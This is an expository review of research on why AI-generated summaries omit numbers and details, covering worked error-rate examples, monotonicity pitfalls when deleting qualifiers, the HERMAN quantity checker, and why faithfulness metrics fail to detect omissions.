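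Zhao and colleagues collected candidate summaries from three systems. Choosing the shortest candidate, instead of the one the system ranked first, lowered the average number of quantities per summary from 0.89 to 0.69 for BART, from 0.65 to 0.62 for BERTSUM and from 0.58 to 0.45 for TConvS2S. Shorter candidates also contain less of everything else, so these figures don't show whether quantities are dropped before other details.

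Trienes and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models*, studied the order in which details disappear. They asked language models to summarise each document in up to 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words, on the assumption that a model with fewer words drops the least important material first. They tested 13 models, including GPT-4o and several versions of Llama, on four kinds of document:

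- 200 abstracts of randomised clinical trials
- 185 related-work sections from papers in computational linguistics
- 106 discussion sections from astrophysics papers
- 90 meeting transcripts

To track what survived, they expressed the content of the documents as questions. GPT-4o read summaries of different lengths and proposed questions that most documents of that kind could answer, such as which condition a trial treated. Software grouped questions with the same meaning, and the researchers merged the remaining duplicates by hand. This left between 10 and 21 questions for each kind of document. A smaller model then answered every question from the full document and split each answer into single claims, and entailment software checked which of the claims each summary supported. The answerability of a question *t* from a summary *s* is the share of claims that pass:

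f(*t*, *s*) = (1 / |*A*ₜ|) × Σ e(*a*, *s*)

Here *A*ₜ is the set of claims in the full answer, the sum runs over every claim *a* in that set, and e(*a*, *s*) is 1 if the summary *s* entails the claim and 0 otherwise. For the pool story, the full answer to "What will the closure save?" contains two claims, that the closure will save money and that the saving is £240,000 a year. A summary that mentions only "a saving" supports the first claim but not the second, so the answerability is 0.5.

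Even 10-word summaries of the trial abstracts usually included the study's focus and the condition it treated. The study's design and the statistical significance of its results appeared mainly in summaries of 100 words or more. The abstracts averaged 290 words, so a summary could be a quarter as long as the original and still lack these details.

The order did not simply follow how common a topic was. Only 26% of the abstracts reported adverse effects, but summaries of those abstracts included them fairly consistently. Summaries of similar length also differed in how much they contained. At 200 words, average answerability was 0.81 for GPT-4o and 0.71 for Llama 3.1.

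The models' choice of content matched expert opinion poorly. Eighteen specialists rated the importance of the questions in their own field from 1 to 5, with three physicians rating those about clinical trials. All three gave statistical results a 5. When Trienes and colleagues converted the content of the models' summaries to the same scale, statistical results came out at 2.5. A study's implications and recommendations came out at 4.6, though the physicians rated them at 2.0 on average. When asked directly, the models rated statistical results at 4.0 on average, well above the 2.5 that their summaries implied.

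Across the four kinds of document, the correlation between what a model included and what the experts considered important was at most 0.35. On the trial abstracts it was 0.34 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.24 for GPT-4o, compared with 0.31 for a baseline that chose sentences at random. The models therefore matched the physicians' priorities hardly better than chance.

The experts did not always agree with each other either. The average correlation was 0.46 between two physicians' ratings and only 0.16 between two astrophysicists' ratings. Trienes and colleagues also warn against treating the ratings as a gold standard, because people may not follow their stated priorities when they write summaries.

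This is the most detailed evidence on how length affects selection, but it bears on quantities only indirectly, because the study did not count numbers separately. Clinical trial results are full of numbers, so a summary that omits the results will usually contain fewer quantities. But a summary can report a statistical result without a number, as in "the difference was significant". The study is also limited to models from 2024 or earlier.

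Some summaries are shorter than they need to be. For the longest lawsuits in the test by Dou and colleagues, the experts wrote about 1,200 words on average, while most of the commercial models wrote between 500 and 800. But length can't explain why GPT-4 included fewer numbers than Claude 2.1 when summarising financial reports. GPT-4's summaries averaged 5.8 numbers in 422 words, while Claude's averaged 11.6 in 230.

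### Figures in tables and late in the source

GPT-4's summaries may lack figures partly because it drew mostly on the start of each report. Cao and colleagues matched near-verbatim sentences in the summaries to sentences in the reports, and more than 60% of GPT-4's came from the first fifth of the report. Reports often begin with an overview, so the researchers shuffled the paragraphs to test whether GPT-4 was selecting by content or by position. GPT-4 still drew mainly on whatever came first, whereas Claude 2 drew evenly on the whole shuffled text. A figure near the end of a report was therefore less likely to reach GPT-4's summary, however important it was.

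The summaries omitted numbers in tables even more often. About 62% of the numbers in the reports appeared only in tables, but such numbers made up just 5% of those in GPT-4's summaries and 8% of those in Claude 2.1's. This is direct evidence that summaries omit quantities, but many of these numbers may not belong in a summary, because managers tend to repeat the most important figures in the text.

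Position may also explain the missing settlements in legal summaries, since Dou and colleagues note that settlement details usually come near the end of the case documents. They also had a model read the documents in chunks and update the checklist after each one, without writing a summary. The resulting checklists captured 28 percentage points more of the information in the experts' summaries than the five best commercial models' summaries did, and 37 points more for settlements. A model could therefore find details that the summaries left out, but a checklist has no length limit, so the comparison does not separate the effect of position from the effect of limited space.

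### Probability divided among several numbers

A vague word can also win because several specific ones compete with each other. Suppose that an article about a landslide gives an early estimate of 11 injured, a later one of 12, and a total of 20 for the whole district. A model has written "The landslide injured" and assigns these probabilities to the next word:

| Next word | Probability |
|---|---|
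| several | 0.30 |
| 11 | 0.25 |
| 12 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 0.15 |
| all other words together | 0.10 |

The three numbers have a combined probability of 0.60, so a number is twice as likely as "several". But each number on its own is less likely than "several", so software that always picks the most probable word will write "The landslide injured several", which is compatible with all three figures.

The result depends on how the software chooses words. Beam search can choose "11" over "several" if the words that follow "11" are more likely than those that follow "several". Sampling in proportion to the probabilities would produce one of the three numbers 60% of the time. Lowering the temperature shifts the balance back towards "several". A temperature of *T* raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.25, the probability of "several"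 rises from 30% to 57% if the remaining 10% is spread thinly over many words.

In a case like this the vague word is also safer, because the model might attach any of the three numbers to the wrong count. So high entropy, which often precedes a hallucination, can instead lead the model to omit the number.

The arithmetic is sound, but it does not show how often this happens in practice. The counts of quantities in this section come from finished summaries and do not include the probabilities of rejected words. The XSum results suggest that the overall effect is small, at least for BART. Although its summaries were generated with beam search, which favours probable wording, they contained quantities more often than the references did. One reason may be that copied numbers face little competition from other wordings, because they involve little uncertainty, as Xu and colleagues' measurements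 suggested. Divided probability is more likely to matter when the source gives several figures for similar things, or when it gives none and the model has to guess.

### Examples and instructions that favour general wording

A summariser trained on human-written summaries also learns how specific to be. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (2023), freelance writers made phrases more general or more specific much more often than an early GPT-3 model, which mostly copied from the article. The study counts both changes together, so it does not show how often the writers removed a detail. If anything, XSum's reference summaries encourage specific wording, since more of them contain a quantity than BERTSUM's or TConvS2S's summaries do. Training that penalises unsupported details can also push a model towards general wording, because the model can avoid the penalty by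 leaving details out.

Prompted language models need no reference summaries, but many still write less specifically than people do. Lyu and Ke (2025), in *Not too long do read*, tested this on biomedical papers. They collected 35,626 pairs of abstracts and summaries from annotated bibliographies, in which researchers describe a cited paper's contribution in a sentence or so. They then had five models with downloadable weights summarise the abstracts, giving each model five example pairs and the length of the human summary as a guide. They used software to count the named entities in every summary.

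| Author | Average words | Entities per 100 words |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 25 | 5.56 |
| gpt-oss | 62 | 6.30 |
| Qwen3 | 153 | 4.90 |
| Gemma 3 | 29 | 4.49 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60 | 4.13 |
| Llama 4 | 43 | 3.46 |

Four of the five models wrote with a lower entity density than the researchers did, and gpt-oss wrote with a higher density. All five models reused more of the abstract's vocabulary than the researchers did, so the four did not lose specifics by rewording more freely. Divided probability is also an unlikely explanation, because Lyu and Ke set the temperature to 1. That setting leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a vague word gains no extra advantage over competing specific ones.

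A summary with a lower density of entities can still contain more of them if it is longer. Multiplying average density by average length gives roughly 1.4 entities in a researcher's summary, 1.3 in one by Gemma 3 and 2.5 in one by DeepSeek-R1, whose summaries were more than twice as long. The averages for Qwen3 and Llama 4 are less reliable because a few of their outputs were extremely long.

The comparison also favours the researchers, who may have drawn on the full paper while the models had only the abstract. The study does not separate quantities from other entities. Its counts probably include dates and numbers as well as names, because its labelling software comes from spaCy, the same family of tools that Zhao and colleagues used to find quantities. A model could therefore reach a low entity density by leaving out the names of genes and institutions while keeping every figure.

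The same limit applies to similar findings for other kinds of text. *Attention Flows* (2026) compared model-written summaries of novels, including some by GPT 5.4, with human-written ones from Wikipedia. The models' summaries averaged fewer named entities per hundred words, particularly names of people. This density was higher when the models received the full novel instead of only its title, so a lack of information caused part of the shortage. In a news example from *GUMSum* (2023), about where retired space shuttles would go, human-written summaries included details such as the time and place of the announcement, while those by the pre-trained systems were much less detailed.

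Instructions can change how specific a summary is. *From Sparse to Dense* (2023) found that GPT-4's summaries had fewer entities per token than human summaries when it was given an ordinary prompt. When asked for successively denser versions, GPT-4 eventually exceeded the human level. Readers preferred summaries almost as dense as the human ones, which suggests that the ordinary prompt produced too little detail and the last versions had too much.

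When Cao and colleagues gave GPT-4 a better prompt, it included more numbers from the financial reports in its summaries. It still used fewer numbers from the tables than Claude 2 did with a simple request for a summary.

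## How does leaving out a detail change the error rate?

Leaving out a date or number usually lowers a summary's error rate, because a missing figure can't be wrong. It also lowers coverage, and if most figures are correct, it removes more true statements than false ones. Deleting a detail can also create an error when the detail limits a word such as "no" or "only". In a 2020 experiment, choosing the shortest candidate summary raised a common precision score more than choosing with software built to check quantities.

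### A worked example

The figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose that a summary makes seven claims. Four are general, such as the claim that a council has voted to close a pool, and each has a 1% chance of being wrong. The other three are quantities, each with a 6% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, so that one error makes another neither more nor less likely, the chance that the whole summary is free of errors is a product:

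0.99⁴ × 0.94³ = 0.961 × 0.831 = 0.798

The summary error rate is therefore 20.2%. Without the quantities, the chance of an error-free summary is 0.99⁴, or 0.961, and the error rate is 3.9%. Leaving them out cuts the error rate by about four-fifths, although the summariser is no more accurate on the details that remain.

Now suppose that the source contains ten important facts and that each correct claim states one of them. With all seven claims, the summary gets 6.78 right on average (4 × 0.99 + 3 × 0.94). Its claim precision is 6.78 out of 7, or 0.97, and its coverage is 6.78 out of 10, or 0.68. The harmonic mean combines precision *P* and coverage *C* into one score that stays low if either of them is low:

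harmonic mean = 2*PC* / (*P* + *C*)

| Quantities kept | Summary error rate | Claim precision | Coverage | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20.2% | 0.97 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 15.1% | 0.97 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 9.7% | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| 0 | 3.9% | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.57 |

The summary without quantities is the best of the four on the first two measures and the worst on the last two. Out of every 100 quantities that the summariser deletes, 6 are wrong and 94 are right. Neither the error rate nor claim precision measures the loss of the 94 correct ones. *Beyond Precision* (2026) makes the same objection to scoring long answers by precision alone, and adds a measure of how many relevant facts an answer includes.

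### How far the example depends on its assumptions

Assuming that errors are independent affects only the summary error rate, because average precision and coverage are the same whether or not errors cluster. If the three quantities are always right or wrong together, as they might be if a model took all three from the wrong event, the error rate for summaries that include them is 9.7% instead of 20.2%, so deleting them has a smaller effect.

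Some evidence suggests that errors cluster only weakly. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write biographies of 183 people from memory. Software split each biography into single facts and checked them against Wikipedia and, if necessary, Google results. The correlation between an error in one fact and an error in the next was only about 0.1, and it was close to zero for facts further apart. The researchers also made opening sentences false, for example by changing a date of birth, and let the model continue. The later sentences were about as accurate as before, at 91.2% compared with 90.8%. Errors in summaries may cluster more, because several figures can come from one misread passage.

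The same study found that factual precision fell as the biographies grew longer, from 94.5% when the researchers asked for 100 words to 90.5% when they asked for 500. They attribute the decline mainly to the model running out of facts it had learned well. That explanation may not apply to a summariser, which is given the facts in its source, but *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (2025) reports that hallucinations in summaries of long documents were concentrated towards the end, especially in longer summaries. Cutting material from the end of a summary could therefore lower its error rate by more than the worked example suggests.

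Some evidence supports the assumption that quantities are wrong more often than other claims. In *Faithful by Design* (2026), an annotator scored 51 model-written summaries of clinical trials on six aspects of faithfulness, from 1 for a clear violation to 3 for full faithfulness. Factual accuracy averaged 2.29 because numerical results were often imprecise or wrong, and only unsupported claims scored lower, at 1.55. These scores come from one person and can't be converted into error rates, so the 6% remains a guess. If quantities were wrong only 1% of the time, like the other claims, deleting them would still lower the summary error rate from 6.8% to 3.9%.

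Coverage depends on how finely someone divides the source into facts. *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026) uses language models to extract an article's claims, then measures the share that a summary supports. GPT-4o extracted an average of 22.4 claims per article and a version of Gemma extracted 14.0, so the same summary can score differently depending on which model extracts the claims. If the source in the worked example contained twenty important facts instead of ten, coverage would fall from 0.34 to 0.20 and the harmonic mean from 0.50 to 0.33, but deleting details would still lower the scores.

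In current models, summaries that include more of the key content can also contain more errors, though they do not always. *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (2026) found that models that reason before they answer included more of the key content than ordinary models of similar size, but were no more faithful. In one pair, the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B scored 93.9% for faithfulness and the ordinary version 95.3%. Each added fact is another chance for an error, though the reasoning itself may also introduce errors.

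### Deleting only the doubtful details

The worked example deletes quantities whether or not they are likely to be wrong. A summariser that could identify the doubtful ones could delete only those and lose much less coverage. Suppose that one of the three quantities has a 16% chance of being wrong and the other two have a 1% chance each, which keeps the average at 6%. The summary error rate is 20.9% with all three. Deleting only the doubtful one lowers the error rate to 5.9% and coverage from 0.68 to 0.59. Deleting the other two as well lowers the error rate by only two more points, to 3.9%, and lowers coverage to 0.40.

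Making a doubtful claim vaguer may be even better than deleting it. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) tested this on five models, including GPT-5.2. Each model wrote a long answer from memory, split it into single claims and stated its confidence in each. For every claim below a chosen confidence threshold, it then wrote a series of less specific versions. Software kept the most specific version whose confidence was above the threshold, or dropped the claim if none qualified. Finally, the model combined the selected claims into a continuous text.

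To measure what a vaguer claim still conveys, Goren and colleagues counted how many things it could describe:

I(*c*) = 1 − log(number of entities that fit claim *c*) / log(number of entities of that type)

Wikidata, a public database, listed 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore has an information score of 0.39, and "born in England" has 0.28. Replacing "born in London" with "born in England" keeps about 70% of the information, while deleting the detail keeps none.

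Goren and colleagues compared using vaguer wording with deleting low-confidence claims. They used a score that combines error at different levels of retained information, where lower is better. On biographies, GPT-5.2 scored 11.6 with deletion and 7.5 with vaguer wording. Across the five models, vaguer wording improved the score by an average of 21% on biographies and 13% on questions about other subjects. The models answered from their own knowledge, and Goren and colleagues caution that summarisation needs its own measures of error and coverage. In a summary, carefully checking uncertain details against the source could resolve many of them, so the exact figure might be able to stay.

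Training a model for accuracy can also make it vaguer. In *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025), two annotators rated the level of detail in texts about 100 subjects. A model trained to be more factual still gave some details, but it was vaguer overall than the comparison model. The study treats vagueness as one way of raising factuality, separate from declining to answer.

### When a sentence stays true without its detail

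The worked example also assumes that deleting a quantity leaves the rest of the summary as accurate as before. This is usually correct, because removing a detail makes a sentence more general, and the general statement follows from the specific one. For example, if sales fell in March, then sales fell. MacCartney and Manning (2007), in *Natural Logic for Textual Inference*, give this as a general rule, with the example that "eat quickly" entails "eat".

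Leaving out a detail usually makes a claim weaker, but after a word such as "no" it can make the claim stronger. "No patient died within 30 days" excludes deaths in the first month, while "no patient died" excludes deaths at any time. MacCartney and Manning give the example of a report that no locally acquired case of rabies had been confirmed in the past two years. It does not support the statement that no rabies cases have been confirmed, because there may have been earlier cases or cases acquired abroad. The shorter sentence uses almost the same words as the original, so a check based on word overlap would probably pass it.

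The effect depends on where in the sentence the detail is:

| Source | After the deletion | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| Sales fell in March. | Sales fell. | Yes |
| No patient died within 30 days. | No patient died. | No |
| Only members may swim before 9 a.m. | Only members may swim. | No |
| All patients over 65 recovered. | All patients recovered. | No |
| All patients recovered within 30 days. | All patients recovered. | Yes |
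| If sales fall by 10%, the shop will close. | If sales fall, the shop will close. | No |
| If sales fall, the shop will close in June. | If sales fall, the shop will close. | Yes |
| Exactly two patients died within 30 days. | Exactly two patients died. | No |

"All" reverses the rule for the people it refers to but not for what happened to them, and "if" reverses it for the condition but not for the consequence. Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues (2019), in *Can neural networks understand monotonicity reasoning?*, list many other words with this effect, including "few", "at most", "without" and "unless". They put "exactly" in a separate class because neither adding nor removing a detail after it is safe. Dropping "within 30 days" from "Two patients died within 30 days" raises a similar problem. The full sentence entails that at least two patients died, but many readers would take "two patients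 died" as the total.

Two reversals cancel each other out. In an example from MacCartney and Manning's *An extended model of natural logic*, "Nobody can enter without a valid passport" entails "Nobody can enter without a passport". "Nobody" and "without" each reverse the rule, so deleting "valid" is safe. A summariser could therefore avoid the problem by keeping every detail in a sentence that contains a negative word, but it would keep some details that it could safely drop.

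Leaving out a detail can also make a true statement false when the statement contains an ordinal or superlative. For example, "our first black President" does not entail "our first president" (Stanford lecture slides, 2014), and a pool may be the first to close since 2019 without being the first ever to close. Dropping adjectives such as "former", "fake" and "alleged" can have the same effect, since an alleged spy may not be a spy. MacCartney and Manning's 2007 program got some of these cases wrong because it treated "former" like any other modifier.

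Dropping a word that expresses doubt can also turn a possibility into a fact. "Sales may have fallen by 3%" does not support "sales fell by 3%". *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) lists this as "omission of qualifiers", one of ten kinds of hallucination that a language model looks for when it judges financial summaries, so a summary can count as hallucinated even if it only leaves words out.

It is unclear how often summarisers make such mistakes, but the worked example shows roughly how often they can make them before deletion stops helping. If removing a quantity had a 2% chance of making the remaining sentence false, the summary error rate would fall from 20.2% to 9.6% instead of 3.9%. If the chance were 6%, the same as the chance that the quantity itself was wrong, deletion would not lower the error rate. Most details in news stories are probably safe to drop. The risk is greater in clinical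 and legal documents, which contain many conditions, exclusions and time limits.

Older entailment software was poor at recognising unsafe deletions. Yanaka and colleagues built a test of 5,382 sentence pairs in which one sentence was more specific than the other, and the leading models of 2019 scored below 55%. On pairs with a reversing word, all of them did worse than a program that always gave the most common answer. Extra training on one direction made the models better at that direction but worse at the other. Today's language models are far more capable, so these scores matter mainly for older summarisation studies that relied on that software.

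People also find these judgements difficult. To build the test, Yanaka and colleagues asked online workers to make part of a sentence more specific, and had three others judge whether the original sentence entailed the new one. All three agreed with the logical rule on only 22% of 15,339 pairs. Some of the sentences were ungrammatical or unnatural, so this figure exaggerates the difficulty. Even so, a human annotator may accept a summary that shortens "no patient died within 30 days" to "no patient died".

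### How HERMAN chooses a summary

Zhao and colleagues built HERMAN, a quantity checker, to lower the error rate without losing correct figures. It selects from the candidate summaries produced by beam search the one whose quantities seem best supported by the article.

The first step is to create training examples. Software finds the quantities in an XSum article and its reference summary. The original reference is an example of a verified summary. To make an unverified one, the software replaces the quantities in the reference with others of the same type, chosen at random from the article. For the Mill Lane story, "The pool will shut on 30 June" could become "The pool will shut on 14 March". The software discards any reference for which it can't find a replacement. This left 190,370 training examples, half verified and half unverified.

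Next, a neural network learns to tell the two kinds apart. Given the article and the summary, it labels each quantity as verified or unverified and gives the whole summary a score between 0 and 1. On test examples made in the same way, it classified about 80% of the summaries correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

Finally, HERMAN scores every candidate summary for an article, and the system outputs the one with the highest score. HERMAN-GLOBAL uses the score for the whole summary, while HERMAN-LOCAL averages the probabilities of the labels on individual quantities, counting the unverified ones as negative. Neither version edits a summary, so if every candidate contains an error, the output will too. HERMAN-GLOBAL kept BART's top-ranked summary only 17% of the time.

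Most of the quantities in XSum's reference summaries do not appear in the article, so many training examples labelled "verified" are unsupported. The replacement quantities, which are labelled "unverified", always come from the article. Training on these labels would teach the network to detect intrinsic errors, where a quantity from the article is misplaced, but to accept extrinsic ones, where the quantity is missing from the article. The network also processes only the first 400 tokens of each article, so it can't check a figure near the end of a long one.

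Another weakness of HERMAN is that its training data contained no summaries without quantities, because a reference without quantities has none to replace. It therefore had no examples from which to learn how to score a vague but faithful summary against one with a doubtful number.

### The shortest candidate

Zhao and colleagues compared HERMAN with two simple alternatives. One chooses the shortest candidate, and the other chooses the candidate that shares the most quantities with the article. They scored the results with ROUGE. ROUGE-1 precision is the share of a summary's words that also occur in the reference, recall is the share of the reference's words that also occur in the summary, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. The results for BART were:

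| Choice of candidate | Quantities per summary | ROUGE-1 precision | ROUGE-1 recall | ROUGE-1 F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART's own choice | 0.89 | 41.5 | 49.6 | 44.6 |
| Shortest | 0.69 | 47.0 | 45.5 | 45.4 |
| Most quantities shared with the article | 0.95 | 41.7 | 49.5 | 44.6 |
| HERMAN-LOCAL | 0.88 | 42.8 | 48.5 | 44.7 |
| HERMAN-GLOBAL | 0.92 | 43.5 | 47.9 | 44.8 |

Choosing the shortest candidate raised precision by 5.4 points, compared with 2.0 for HERMAN-GLOBAL. It also produced the best F1 for BART, on ROUGE-1 and on the two other versions of ROUGE, which compare word pairs and longer sequences. The paper's text says HERMAN-GLOBAL had the best F1, but in its results this is true only for the other two summarisers, BERTSUM and TConvS2S, where HERMAN-GLOBAL beat the original choices by no more than about 0.3 points. The shortest candidate had the highest precision for all three summarisers.

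Much of this gain comes from choosing shorter summaries. Dividing recall by precision gives a rough estimate of a summary's length relative to the reference. By this estimate, the shortest candidates were about 19% shorter than BART's own choices. They contained 22% fewer quantities, so quantities disappeared at only a slightly higher rate than other words. HERMAN-GLOBAL's choices were about 8% shorter than BART's, so some of its gain in precision probably also came from length. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that choosing the shortest candidate works well for anyone who does not mind losing specific quantities.

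HERMAN-GLOBAL did not achieve its gain by dropping quantities. The average number of quantities per summary rose slightly for BART, from 0.65 to 0.81 for BERTSUM, and from 0.58 to 0.78 for TConvS2S. The number of TConvS2S summaries with at least one quantity increased by 26%, and the number with a date by 60%. Zhao and colleagues conclude from these counts and the ROUGE scores that HERMAN includes quantities and includes them correctly. The counts support the claim that it includes them, but the claim that they are correct is doubtful because ROUGE does not measure errors.

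Suppose the reference is "The Mill Lane pool will shut on 30 June". A summary that changes the date to 14 March still shares seven of its nine words with the reference, for a precision of 78%. "The Mill Lane pool will shut" scores 100%, although it omits the date. "Councillors are closing the pool at the end of June" is faithful and includes an approximate date, but it scores 30% because only three of its ten words match. On XSum, a summary can also score higher by reproducing an unsupported number from the reference.

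### What readers thought of HERMAN's choices

Zhao and colleagues also ran a small test with three volunteers. In each of 37 trials, the volunteers saw an article, its reference summary and two nearly identical summaries that differed in one quantity. One summary was the summariser's original choice and the other was HERMAN-GLOBAL's. Each volunteer chose the summary whose quantity was more faithful. Three further trials with obvious errors tested whether the volunteers were paying attention.

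All three volunteers agreed in 19 trials, preferring HERMAN's choice in 12 and the original in 7. In the other 18, the majority preferred HERMAN's choice in nine and the original in nine. The result slightly favours HERMAN, but if the two versions were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 7 would occur by chance about 36% of the time.

One article reported more than 1,000 cuts to savings rates in the past year. The original summary said more than 1,500, and HERMAN correctly replaced it with a candidate summary that said more than 1,000. Another article described the death of a three-year-old girl in a road accident. The original summary gave her age correctly, but HERMAN replaced it with one that said she was six.

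In 21 trials, at least two volunteers considered both summaries equally unfaithful, even though they had to choose one. One article reported that shares in the bookmaker Paddy Power Betfair had fallen by more than 5%. The original summary gave the fall as 6%, and the one HERMAN chose gave it as 7%. All the volunteers preferred 6%, apparently because it was closer. HERMAN also selected the summary with the 9.5% rise in car insurance premiums. The volunteers preferred it to one that said 9%, although both figures were wrong.

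The test did not include a summary that left the quantity out, so it provides no evidence on whether readers prefer a missing number to a wrong one. In the Paddy Power example, "shares fell after the company reported a loss" would have avoided the error, as would "shares fell by more than 5%", which keeps the figure. HERMAN could have selected either summary only if it was among the candidates.

### Counting mentions separately from mistakes

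A study can show the effect of omission by reporting how often the system mentions each detail and how often it is right when it does. Fadeev, Mollaev and colleagues (2025) did this in *LATTE* for descriptions of bank clients. They calculated statistics from each client's card transactions and had a language model turn them into a short description. The descriptions helped another model predict a client's age group or gender, or whether the client would leave the bank. The input was a list of statistics instead of an article, but the language model still had to select facts and restate them faithfully.

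A second language model, Llama 3.1 8B, extracted four of the statistics from a sample of the descriptions, and software compared the extracted values with the originals. The table gives the share of descriptions that mentioned each statistic and, in brackets, the share of those mentions that were correct.

| Statistic | Clients who may leave | Gender dataset | Age dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| First merchant category | 35.6% (100%) | 24.6% (100%) | 37.9% (100%) |
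| Second merchant category | 39.0% (100%) | 26.6% (100%) | 39.7% (100%) |
| Length of the transaction period | 100% (98.3%) | 100% (99.0%) | 100% (99.1%) |
| Share of days with transactions | 93.2% (98.2%) | 95.4% (92.4%) | 94.0% (99.1%) |

The merchant categories have the highest accuracy, with no errors at all, but most descriptions left them out. Multiplying the percentage of descriptions that state a fact by the percentage of those statements that are correct gives the fact's coverage, which is the share of all descriptions that state it correctly. In the first dataset, coverage is 36% for the first merchant category and 98% for the length of the period, even though descriptions made a few errors about the length.

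These descriptions left out category names more often than numbers, the opposite of what one might expect from a summariser that avoids quantities. The instructions may partly explain this, since they asked the model to turn numbers into patterns of behaviour, and the length of the period and the share of active days help describe how regularly someone spends.

Fadeev and colleagues sampled 200 descriptions from each dataset, but the perfect scores are based on fewer examples. Percentages such as 35.6% and 93.2% can't be shares of exactly 200. All the figures for the first dataset fit a total of 59 descriptions, which would mean the first merchant category appeared in only 21. Even if all 21 mentions were correct, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 13%.

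A sample description also contains mistakes that the check would not have caught. The input listed the client's top three categories as supermarkets, cash withdrawals and telecommunications, with average amounts of 2,770, 45,969 and 8,140 roubles. The description gave the correct amount for cash withdrawals but swapped the amounts for supermarkets and telecommunications. It also said that cash withdrawals made up 4% of transactions, which was the input's figure for supermarkets. All the categories and numbers came from the input, but three of the numbers were attached to the wrong category.

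## Can faithfulness metrics and leaderboards see an omission?

Most faithfulness metrics can't detect an omission. They split a summary into sentences, questions or claims and check each one against the source, so they never check a fact that the summary leaves out. Leaderboards built on these metrics can't detect omissions either, although one also publishes each model's average summary length. Measures that compare a summary with a list of expected facts do count omissions, and by these measures leading models from 2025 appear to have left out more than they made up on a set of legal cases. A 2026 index for quantities also responds to omissions, but faults in its formula make its scores hard to interpret.

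### What the metrics compute

Entailment metrics use software that estimates whether one text follows from another. SummaC, a common example, compares every sentence of the summary with every sentence of the source. In its simplest form, the score is

score(*s*) = (1 / *n*) × Σᵢ maxⱼ e(*d*ⱼ, *s*ᵢ)

Here *n* is the number of sentences in the summary, and e(*d*ⱼ, *s*ᵢ) is the estimated probability that source sentence *d*ⱼ entails summary sentence *s*ᵢ. The software takes the highest probability for each summary sentence and averages them. A source sentence that matches nothing in the summary has no effect on the score.

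Leaving something out can even raise the score. Suppose a summary of the pool story has two correct sentences, one about the closure that scores 0.97 and one about the petition that scores 0.85. The average is 0.91. Deleting the petition sentence raises it to 0.97, and deleting any sentence that scores below the average has the same effect of raising it.

A faithfulness metric can also give a correct sentence a lower score for including more detail. "Councillors in Tarnley decided on 14 March to shut the Mill Lane pool, a move that will save £240,000 a year" combines facts from two source sentences, and neither entails it alone. "Councillors in Tarnley decided to shut the Mill Lane pool" follows from one source sentence, so a metric that compares single sentences may score it higher, although both versions are faithful. AlignScore, a later metric, reduces this problem by comparing the summary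 with longer chunks of the source.

Question-answering metrics such as FEQA generate questions from details in the summary. For the faithful pool summary, the software might pick out "14 March" and generate the question "When did councillors decide to shut the pool?" A second model answers the question from the source, and the score depends on how well its answer matches "14 March". If the summary gives no date, the software generates no question about one. QuestEval is a partial exception, because it also generates questions from the source and tries to answer them from the summary.

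Claim-checking metrics split the summary into single claims and look for evidence for each. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) describe four in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*. FActScore is the share of all extracted claims that the evidence supports. SAFE first discards irrelevant claims. VeriScore discards opinions and hypothetical statements, then averages the scores of the remaining claims. FaStFact looks up evidence only for claims it can't label confidently without it. All four are versions of claim precision, so the vague pool summary would get full marks because all three of its claims are supported.

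Finally, a developer can instruct a language model to rate a summary. The model could take omissions into account, but rating consistency with the source does not require this.

### The missing loan provisions

Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026), in *CHI*, use a bank's results to illustrate the problem. The source reports revenue of $42.4 billion, up 21%, and net interest income of $22.9 billion. It also reports $1.5 billion in loan loss provisions (money set aside for loans that may not be repaid) and mentions concerns about a recession. The summary gives the revenue and net interest income but omits the provisions.

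MiniCheck, a small model trained to check sentences against a document, would give this summary a perfect score of 1.0 because the source supports every sentence. An investor who read only the summary would learn that income rose but nothing about the expected losses. This example is an illustration with no recorded test, but the score follows from how the metric works. A strict checker might object that the summary says net interest income rose, while the source text that Katwe and colleagues quote gives only the amount.

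SummEval contains 16 systems' summaries of 100 CNN/DailyMail articles, with human ratings. Seven systems got a perfect average score from MiniCheck, and most of the others scored above 0.85. Many of these systems copied heavily, so there was little unsupported content to find. Human raters still distinguished between the systems because they also scored relevance, coherence and fluency. For individual summaries, MiniCheck agreed with human ratings of consistency better than any other metric in the comparison, with a correlation of 0.38. MiniCheck detects unsupported statements reasonably well, but a high score shows only that it found few of them.

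### Raising a score with empty phrases

If a metric rewards summaries for containing nothing wrong, text with no content should score well. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) tested something close to this in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, using two pieces of text that contain no facts from any source. One was the phrase "the document discusses", which they built from word pairs that were unusually common in the highest-scoring fifth of summaries for each metric. The other was a sentence asserting that the summary was consistent with the document.

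Empty assertions used alone in place of a summary scored more than 0.2 points higher than the real summaries on SummaC, AlignScore, MiniCheck and UniEval. When added to the end of a real summary, they raised its score by 0.1 to 0.15 points, about as much as correcting a factual error did. In one example, chosen because the effect was large, adding an empty assertion to a sentence about the UK release date of the PlayStation 4 raised its AlignScore from 0.33 to 0.76.

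The test with the phrase alone is the closest the study comes to testing omission, since the phrase leaves out everything in the source. But it is an extreme case, and the metrics were never designed for such odd text. Ramprasad and Wallace did not remove a date or number from an otherwise normal summary, so their results don't show how much a metric rewards ordinary vagueness.

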